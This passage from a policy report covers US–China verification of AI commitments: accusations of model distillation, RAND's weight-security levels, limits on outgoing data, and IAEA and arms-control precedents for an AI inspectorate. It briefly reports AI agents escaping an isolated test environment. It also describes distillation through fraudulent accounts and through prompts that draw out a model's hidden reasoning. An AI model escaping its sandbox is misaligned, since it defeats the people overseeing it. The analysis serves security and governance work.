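| Z.AI | Billions of tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies said the companies hid their identities using false accounts and resellers that removed identifying data, and switched automatically to another access route when a developer blocked one. In some prompts, the companies asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, which could reveal reasoning that the developer hides from customers.

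China rejects all of these accusations. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) quotes an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, who called the charges a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry. CNN reports that a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, credited the country's progress to self-reliance and told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. None of the six companies answered reporters' requests for comment. The agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than saying it ordered them.

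The accusations are specific enough for American developers to check against their own records, but the public cannot check them. The broadest accusation is the hardest to establish. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Counting the questions a company put to American models cannot show how much of its own model's ability came from the answers. Training records could, but companies would be especially reluctant to show them to a foreign inspector.

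Distillation is also hard to spot one account at a time. Anthropic says three Chinese laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer. The agencies therefore want developers to share what they know about suspicious traffic, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers while telling legitimate researchers about the changes. Altered answers could spoil an inspection, because a foreign tester whose questions resembled distillation might receive them and draw false conclusions about the model. Testers would therefore need registered accounts and a written assurance that the developer had not altered their answers.

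Bessent responded to the advisory by threatening sanctions. Lim and Kok quote George Chen of the Asia Group, an American consultancy, who thinks the dialogue could take up distillation at later meetings, once the two sides trust each other more.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study gives developers and governments a common scale for the security of model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, estimated which attacks each of five classes of attacker could carry out, and described a security level that would probably stop each class. Each level includes the requirements of all the levels below it.

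| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, logs of who opened them, more than a password to log in |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; restricted and logged visits; tests by outside experts |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | A few central copies, software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
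| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, no phones nearby, four independent layers |
| 5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

A security layer is independent if it would still hold after every other layer failed. RAND judged that nobody could reach security level 5 in 2024 and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, begins to turn that level into requirements for data centres.

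The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the measures at level 3 would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents the levels as a guide, not a compliance standard. Two governments could use them to state a goal, but they would have to write their own terms before either could accuse the other of breaking a promise.

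Developers' public claims are hard to place on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. It designed them mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not aim to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. This protection is close to RAND's level 3, except that level 3 also covers insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in February 2025, recommends levels from RAND's scale for models with particular dangerous abilities, but these are goals and don't show what security the company has built.

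No known public audit places a leading developer at any of the five levels. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers do not state their level and offers only an estimate. The speaker adds that some researchers still keep weights on their own laptops, though this is becoming less common. A company that allows this has not reached level 2, whatever its other defences. The Hugging Face intrusion is another reason for doubt, because OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

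### Preparing a site for visitors

A rival's inspectors may include its intelligence officers, so an inspected site needs protection at RAND's security level 4 or above. At level 4, RAND rules out any third-party access to the weights or the protected area around them, so foreign inspectors cannot work beside the servers. They need a separate place to work, and the owner's staff have to bring them the agreed evidence there.

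The owner should start by limiting the number of copies that could be stolen. Under RAND's security level 3, the owner would keep the weights in a few central places and allow no more than 20 people to copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each copy. Having fewer copies also makes inspection simpler, because the inspectors might ask to see every one.

No single person should be able to release a file or change the software that guards the weights. At level 4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing such a change and accepting it, so that an attacker who takes over two employees' computers cannot approve the change overnight. Inspections would make this rule harder to follow, because visitors often make urgent requests and may suspect a host who asks them to wait. The two sides should agree in advance that a day's delay does not count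 as obstruction.

The inspection room should have its own computers, which hold only the material for that visit and have no network connection or working USB ports. Visitors would leave their phones outside and submit their notes for review before taking them away. The computers should stay in the room afterwards, since the owner can no longer trust a machine that a rival's experts have handled. RAND warns that checking people for hidden electronics may become harder over time.

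Logs should record who entered, which files they opened and what left the room. At level 4, the logs pass through hardware that sends data in only one direction, so an intruder cannot alter old entries. The owner could use the logs to trace a leak, and honest inspectors could use them to show they had not caused it.

RAND recommends that companies screen employees with access to the weights every six months. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A host cannot investigate foreign visitors as thoroughly. It can refuse individual visitors and escort everyone it admits, but it should still assume that one of them is a spy. It should also monitor its escorts, because the visitors may try to recruit them.

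Before the first real visit, the company could hire outsiders to act as inspectors and try to smuggle something out. Until several developers have passed such tests, the two sides would do better to start with offices that keep release records and hold no weights.

### How long a file takes to leave

Frontier weights are bulky, and a site can take advantage of this by limiting how much data leaves it. Suppose a weight file is one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and the hardware lets out one gigabyte a day. A thief who used the whole allowance would need

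1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,000 days

or about two years and nine months. The guards would have all that time to notice, and the model would be out of date before the last piece arrived.

A thief may not need the whole file, however. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but models still work fairly well with 4-bit weights, so a stolen copy could be a quarter of the size. In many models, part of the weights may also be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful content is at least ten times smaller than the file.

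| What the thief wants | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| The complete weight file | 1,000 GB | 1,000 days |
| A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model | 250 GB | 250 days |
| The useful content, on RAND's cautious assumption | 100 GB | 100 days |
| A million lines of source code, at 40 characters a line | 0.04 GB | 58 minutes |

One gigabyte a day is a generous allowance. It adds up to 36.5 per cent of the file over a year, while RAND suggests a ceiling of about 5 per cent at level 4. That ceiling would allow about 50 gigabytes a year, so even the 100 gigabytes of useful content would take about two years to steal. The ceiling has to apply to the whole site, because ten accomplices with separate allowances of one gigabyte a day would finish ten times sooner.

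Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The critics have a point about machines that serve the public, since a chatbot that sends ten million two-kilobyte answers a day sends out 20 gigabytes. A strict limit is more practical for stored copies, research machines and the inspection room, where people have little reason to move large files.

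The last row of the table shows why the limit does little to protect source code. Even at 50 gigabytes a year, a thief could extract a million lines of code in about seven hours, or sooner by compressing it first. Many of the most valuable ideas are smaller than that. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the methods behind AI progress, some of which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. These methods are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and RAND considers them far harder to contain than weights. Engineers also need to read and change code every day, whereas most people who use weights never have to see them. Protecting code therefore depends on limiting how many people see it and how much each person sees, which is the purpose of a guarded reading room.

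### Uranium, blueprints and weights

Nuclear material has mass, which helps its guards detect theft. Inspectors can weigh what a plant holds and compare it with its records, because any theft reduces the amount left. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb.

This kind of accounting has gaps too. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a worker at a laboratory in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a little at a time, keeping each theft within the losses the plant considered normal. A patient thief could stay under a data limit in the same way. Police happened to arrest Smirnov at a railway station and recovered the uranium, so nobody else could use it. But an AI company that caught a thief with a drive full of weights could not be sure that there were no other copies.

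Nuclear designs, like code, can be copied and spread while the owner still has the originals. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 with designs for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Pakistan built machines from them, and Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

A rival with stolen training code still needs chips and data, just as a country with centrifuge drawings still has to build the plant and find the uranium. Stolen weights take much less work to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights can spread as easily as a blueprint, but they are almost ready to use. Paul Scharre says in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that one person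 leaking a model is enough to spread it.

### Keeping models from criminals and terrorists

Better security on either side keeps dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, but also from the other side's spies. In his letters, Khanna warned that theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead. The two governments share an interest in preventing theft by such groups, but not in preventing theft by China.

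Measures at RAND's security level 3 should stop crime syndicates, terrorist groups and disloyal employees, but leading state agencies could often still get through. The two governments could agree on level 3 as a minimum for closed frontier models without giving up much of their ability to spy on each other. Each would work towards levels 4 and 5 on its own and keep the details secret.

Theft by states can also help criminals. The US National Security Agency lost control of some of its hacking tools, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used one of them to infect about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. If a spy agency copied a rival's weights, they would be held at one more site that needs guarding, and another group of employees could leak them. Each government should weigh this risk against the intelligence it hopes to gain, though neither is likely to stop spying because of it.

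Open-weight models weaken the case for mutual security, because a criminal who already has a capable one gains from stealing a closed model only the abilities that the open model lacks. The gain could still be large if the developer withheld the closed model because of its capabilities in cyberattacks or biology, and a common minimum security standard would be most useful for such models.

The agreement should also cover what happens when security fails. If a gang stole a closed model from a Chinese or American company, hospitals and banks in the other country would need a warning so they could prepare for attacks that used it. The two governments could list confirmed weight theft among the events they report through their incident channel.

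## Setting up an inspectorate on the IAEA model

Once a developer has secured its weights and code, the two governments have to agree on who may visit, what the visitors may ask to see, and what happens if they find a violation. The IAEA has more experience of this than any other body. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained almost 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its safeguards department had about 870 staff from nearly 100 countries in 2022, including about 275 inspectors, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2022).

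### One plant under safeguards

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons builds a plant that mixes plutonium with uranium to make reactor fuel. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it has promised to place all its nuclear material under safeguards (IAEA, 2015). It does so through a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which gives inspectors the legal right to enter the plant.

A government tells the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. It fills in a questionnaire on the plant's layout, the nuclear material it will hold, the route this material will take, and how staff will measure it. Inspectors compare the answers with the building during construction, before concrete covers some of the pipes. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors* advises designers to plan for inspection from the first drawings, because altering a finished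 plant is slow and expensive.

When the plant starts work, the operator keeps accounts of its material, much as a bank does of its money. Over each period, it calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500, ships 480 and then measures 217 in stock, 200 + 500 − 480 − 217 = 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. The gap may be a measurement error, material stuck in the pipes or material that someone has taken. Inspectors make their own measurements and judge whether errors could explain it. That judgement gets harder as plants grow. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, its accounts are uncertain by 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs.

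Seals and cameras therefore supplement the accounts. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records what happens in a storage area when no inspector is there. The IAEA safeguards glossary of 2022 lists the usual ways to evade these checks, which include falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have gone. Inspectors can counter such borrowing by visiting both plants on the same day.

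IAEA inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to a plutonium plant, but they make some visits without warning. The government may reject an individual inspector, but if it keeps doing so, the agency's director general can take the matter to its 35-country board.

Each year the IAEA publishes a conclusion about every country under safeguards. If inspectors find a breach that the government does not correct, the board can declare the country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. ABP Live's *IAEA And The Security Council* points out that the board has considerable discretion over when to do this. The council then needs nine votes, and no veto from a permanent member, to take binding action.

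### Eight kilograms and one month

Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It also estimates how long a country with everything else ready would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The table combines these glossary figures with detection goals from a set of IAEA training slides.

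| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from most other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

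The agency uses these numbers to decide how often to send inspectors. A store of fresh reactor fuel needs far fewer visits than a store of plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The goals are a compromise, since a country that already had plutonium metal could finish the parts in ten days and still have almost three weeks before the detection deadline.

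Nobody has agreed on such figures for AI, but negotiators could derive them in the same way. Suppose each side promises to announce any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An advanced chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. With *N* chips, a secret run would take

10²⁶ ÷ (*N* × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

| Chips at the site | Time for a secret run | Possible interval between checks |
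|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | Two weeks |
| 10,000 | About 9½ months | Four months |
| 1,000 | Almost 8 years | None, unless the site is linked to others |

The promise and the assumptions are invented. The main difficulty is that the answers would soon be out of date. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, whereas better chips and training methods keep reducing the time and computing needed to reach a given ability. A developer can also give an existing model new abilities with much less computing than the original training used. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that some important changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds. Scheduled visits could not catch those changes in time.

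### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked what a country had declared. They regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found its declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers.

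The IAEA responded in 1993 with a plan to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its existing agreement. A country that accepts it reports more of its nuclear work, including research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material, and lets inspectors visit more places. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also take swabs to test for traces of uranium or plutonium.

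When a country has both agreements in force, the IAEA may conclude that *all* nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. The IAEA reports that it drew this broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries with both agreements in 2024. For countries without the protocol, it can conclude only that declared material remains in peaceful use.

An AI inspectorate limited to declared data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. It might account for every chip at those sites while a laboratory trained a forbidden model elsewhere. Inspectors would need the right to ask about other sites and some independent information about where to look.

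### Managed access

A country may fear that inspectors with wider rights will discover its commercial or military secrets. Under the Additional Protocol, it can ask for managed access. If the agreed limits would keep inspectors from answering their question, the country has to offer another way to answer it.

In 2004, Brazil and the IAEA disagreed over how much inspectors could see at Brazil's new enrichment plant at Resende. Brazil had put screens around the centrifuges, saying that it wanted to protect their design. The IAEA needed to verify that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it too far, which it could do without seeing how the centrifuges worked. After months of argument, the two sides agreed that inspectors could examine the pipes and valves around the machines while much of the equipment stayed covered.

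The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for managed access that an AI company could adopt almost unchanged. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. Random choice is especially useful for a large data centre. If a company has hidden forbidden equipment in 10 of 100 rooms and inspectors open 20 at random, they have about a 90 per cent chance of opening at least one that contains it.

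The host may still hide too much, so before a visit begins, the two sides should write down the question the inspectors have to answer and agree on what to do if limits on access keep them from answering it. Otherwise, each argument over access would become a diplomatic dispute.

### Sites the nuclear powers choose themselves

The United States, China and the three other nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to accept comprehensive safeguards. Under voluntary-offer agreements, they list facilities that the IAEA may inspect, and the agency selects some of them for inspection. They can also withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA's 2024 conclusion for these five countries covered only material "in selected facilities", as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports.

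Beijing and Washington might find a similar arrangement for AI attractive because each could offer a few civilian data centres and leave out those that serve its armed forces. Inspecting the offered sites would give inspectors practice and show companies that a visit need not stop their work. But a clean report on those sites would not be evidence about the others. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better model for obtaining evidence about a rival's most sensitive sites.

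### How Americans and Russians inspected each other

New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, counting each bomber as one warhead. Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, compared with 28 under START I. Ten could be at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed weapons.

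An inspecting team gave at least 32 hours' notice of its visit, but named the base only after it had landed. The host then had to stop moving missiles at that base. At a missile base, the commander told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and they picked one missile to check. The host opened the missile's front section but kept the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The inspectors could also use radiation detectors to check that an object was non-nuclear, as the host claimed.

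Because the visitors chose the missile, the host could not prepare one for inspection and lie about the rest. Reciprocity also kept both sides fairly cooperative, because the United States could expect Russia to delay American inspectors in Siberia if it delayed Russian inspectors in Montana. The two countries carried out 328 inspections this way before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020.

The visits never resumed, partly because of the same reciprocity that had helped to make them work. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States stopped sending it certain data and withdrew visas from Russian inspectors.

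New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer did not restore inspections. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. No successor treaty with inspections is known to have entered into force, so the two countries depend mainly on satellites and other intelligence to count each other's weapons.

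The United States and China have never had a treaty of this kind. Both receive inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, so neither rejects foreign inspectors on principle. Under that convention, a member that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection. But the 1998 American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse one if it could threaten national security. China would probably want the same right at its AI laboratories, and if both countries used it, there could be very little left to inspect.

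### Countries that shut inspectors out

The IAEA missed Iraq's hidden programme, but it caught North Korea making a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. Inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency demanded access to two sites that seemed to hold waste from this work, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

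A deal with the United States froze North Korea's nuclear programme from 1994 until late 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA could not carry out safeguards there from the end of 2002 until July 2007, and has not been able to since April 2009, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). The agency now relies mainly on satellite images, which can show a new building but not how much uranium is inside. On 18 November 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that North Korea had finished the exterior of an extension to its enrichment plant at Yongbyon in late October, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

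Iran's case is more complicated because inspectors there have faced both concealment and war. Wasil (2024) recalls in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that whistleblowers revealed a secret programme, inspectors confirmed violations, and sanctions helped bring Iran to the negotiating table. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit enrichment and accept much deeper inspection. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran then gradually abandoned the limits.

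On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. That September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran declared the agreement dead on 20 November, the day the board passed a new resolution on Iran, according to a text of the IAEA's latest report published by the Iranian site Tabnak.

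Another war began on 28 February 2026, and Iranian nuclear facilities were attacked again. On 9 September, almost 15 months after finding Iran in non-compliance, the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report it to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China can veto any action by the council, so action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The council did impose sanctions after the board last reported Iran, in 2006.

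Before the 2025 attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remained at one site, but it cannot check. In its report of 13 November 2026, it said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The uranium may all still be in place, but the inspectors have no evidence either way.

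Inspectors have recently visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say that no technical obstacle prevents visits to the bombed sites, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*. Iran says that inspectors cannot visit them safely. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA cannot demand inspections of attacked sites until it condemns the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*.

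Brundage points out that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the inspectors' main findings. He adds that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder for inspectors to establish than how much uranium it has enriched. An AI inspectorate would have the same trouble establishing intentions. It could count a laboratory's chips but might never learn that the laboratory planned to switch off a safety feature.

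Iran's complaint also applies to AI, because a government that opens its data centres will worry that it is giving its rival a list of targets. The United States and China could promise not to attack the sites they list, as India and Pakistan do, and could extend the promise to cyberattacks. The promise might not hold in a war, though.

### Ninety-nine mechanisms in 33 treaties

A few famous cases can mislead, so it helps to look at arms control more broadly. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University of 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They sorted the inspectors into three types: states that inspect each other, bodies set up by the treaty, and existing organisations appointed by the parties.

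Institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of multilateral cases but only 4.9 per cent of bilateral ones, where states nearly always inspected each other. Two countries can manage visits to each other, but a hundred would need thousands of separate arrangements if each inspected all the others. An international team's report is also harder to dismiss as one rival's propaganda.

Institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. All ten clauses forbidding interference with satellites and other national surveillance were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. Such clauses would suit an AI agreement because each government will want to watch the other's data centres itself, whatever an inspectorate reports.

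Andersson Sundén and colleagues did this work during a two-day research event in April 2026. They counted what treaties provide for but did not measure how well those provisions worked, so the figures are not evidence that institutional inspectors catch more cheating. All the bilateral examples they name are between Washington and Moscow, so they may reflect the habits of those two governments more than a general rule.

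For a treaty with many members, they propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They reject bilateral exchanges as insufficient for global AI. The new organisation is a sensible long-term aim, but their own figures suggest that two countries starting alone would normally inspect each other.

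### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

The best-known case against the comparison is *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), published by Chatham House, a London think tank. Afina and Lewis point out that nuclear weapons require plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar materials, which are hard to make and which inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. AI is mostly software that people can copy and use for almost anything, and open-source releases spread it further. They conclude that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI. They would prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which controls how new medicines reach the market, and an international scientific panel like the one on climate change.

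Brundage replies that computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. He thinks inspectors could keep track of the ten largest data centres and ten most capable models, since each costs billions of dollars, but the hundredth largest would be much harder to track.

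Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no side on whether to create such an agency. She examines which of 24 IAEA tools could apply to AI. Several have nothing to do with radioactivity. One is a database that searches news, scientific papers and social media twice a day for signs of nuclear work. Analysts then remove the errors, and some spend only five minutes a day on it. Researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission. They could, for example, compare announcements of new models with chip shipments and notice a laboratory that had bought far more chips than its published work required.

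Krawec rates voluntary reports by developers as moderately feasible. She rates the feasibility of a compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre as low, because it would need an authority with the power to demand it. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the ranking is plausible, and it shows that much of the work the IAEA does could begin for AI before any inspectorate exists.

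The two sides of this dispute are partly discussing different things. Afina and Lewis are right that inspectors could not count copies of a model the way the IAEA counts fuel rods, but a hundred thousand chips, with their power lines and cooling, are harder to hide than a file, as Brundage argues. An inspectorate could therefore verify a promise about large training runs much better than a promise that nobody has a copy of certain weights. Rules on what a model may do fall between these cases and depend on the technical checks described later.

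### Choices for an AI inspectorate

Negotiators would have to settle at least six matters. The last column of the table lists possible starting points for the United States and China, assuming they have already agreed on a limit or promise that inspectors would check.

| Choice | Nuclear or chemical precedent | A reasonable first step |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Each other's officials (New START) or international employees (IAEA) | Teams from both countries, with a small joint office |
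| Kind of visit | Routine visits, or challenge visits on suspicion | An equal yearly quota, with the visitors choosing the site |
| Sites | All declared sites, or those the host offers | The largest data centres, including some that the host did not propose |
| Trigger | A schedule, a state's accusation or a sensor reading | Mostly the quota, plus agreed warning signs |
| Who receives findings | The two parties, or an international board | Both governments, with a short public statement |
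| Response to a violation | Talks, suspension of duties, or the Security Council | Written questions, an extra visit, then matching suspension |

**Staff.** Politics currently favours national teams of inspectors over an international staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council on AI's dangers on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press reported, but the United States continued to reject a global body to govern AI. A year earlier its representative, Michael Kratsios, had told the council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". China is more open to new institutions and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, but a body for cooperation need not have inspectors. The United States could still agree with another government to visit each other's sites without accepting a global regulator.

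In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, former nuclear rivals, created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The IAEA also inspects both countries. A joint American and Chinese office could similarly train inspection teams, keep records and write a common report. If more countries joined, an international body could take over some of the work.

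Recruiting inspectors may be harder than deciding who should employ them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Fifty engineers paid $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, more than the budget of the US government's centre for testing models. The OPCW also loses experience because its inspectors can stay for only seven years. An AI inspectorate could borrow company engineers for short periods, but it would have to prevent them from inspecting a competitor they might later work for.

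The independent evaluators that Amodei proposes placing inside each laboratory could also staff the inspectorate. Anthropic committed to the idea when he published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice a change to a model on the day it happened, which a visiting inspector with a yearly quota could not do.

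The INF Treaty is a partial precedent between rivals. For 13 years, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But they stayed outside the production halls. An embedded evaluator would work inside, and neither government is likely to give a foreigner that position, so the evaluators would be a domestic safeguard. They could still help an agreement if each government let its own evaluators sign the declarations it sent abroad and answer questions about them. A rival would have to decide how far to trust someone who lives under the other government's laws, and Chinese officials may doubt an American evaluator as much as Americans doubt a Chinese one.

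No OPCW member has ever asked for a challenge inspection, although the organisation can send a team with 12 hours' notice. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this partly on politics, because states hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful protector. They would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. But a rise in electricity use might come from a heatwave or new customers, so a warning should first lead to a written question, and to a visit only if the answer does not explain the change.

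An equal quota avoids both problems because nobody has to justify a visit, but speed would still matter. After a team arrives for a challenge inspection, the host can take up to 108 hours to let it into the site. A chemical plant is hard to clean in that time, but an engineer can delete a file in seconds. The host would have to preserve its computer logs from the moment the visitors named the site, just as the Americans and Russians stopped moving missiles at a site once inspectors had named it.

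Each side should declare all its data centres above an agreed size, and inspectors should choose which ones to visit. Excluding military sites would make the agreement easier to sign, but would also give each side somewhere to hide things. One compromise is to count the chips at military sites without checking what the chips are used for. The parties could also leave military sites out at first, as long as neither claimed that the inspections showed what the other's armed forces were doing.

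The IAEA keeps countries' detailed declarations confidential and publishes general conclusions. An AI inspectorate could give both governments the full record and tell the public, in a sentence or two, only whether inspectors had completed their work. It should have at least three possible conclusions: the evidence supports the declaration, contradicts it, or is insufficient. The IAEA's experience in Iran shows why the last is needed. A government told only that inspectors found no violation may not realise that they were denied access.

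**Violations.** Like the IAEA, the OPCW relies largely on the Security Council and individual countries for enforcement, as Wasil explains. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 after finding that Syria had used chemical weapons, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Referral to the council would work even less well against the United States or China, because each could veto action against itself. It would also be slow compared with AI development. The IAEA's board took nearly 15 months to refer Iran, and AI developers released several generations of models in that time.

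The two countries would have to respond to violations themselves. New START had a joint commission where officials could raise complaints in private, which is useful when a violation may be a mistake. An AI agreement could require an answer within a few days and an extra visit within two weeks. If these steps failed, the injured side could suspend a matching duty, such as a data exchange, and restore it when the other side complied. The injured side should be slow to suspend the incident channel, which both countries would need most during a dispute.

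A matching response may also fail. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after years of complaints had no effect. The treaty could not make Russia give up the missile, but it gave the United States a clear rule to cite when explaining the danger to its allies. An AI inspectorate would be similarly limited. It could give a government earlier and better evidence of a broken promise, but the government would still have to decide how to respond.

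## Letting a rival's experts read source code

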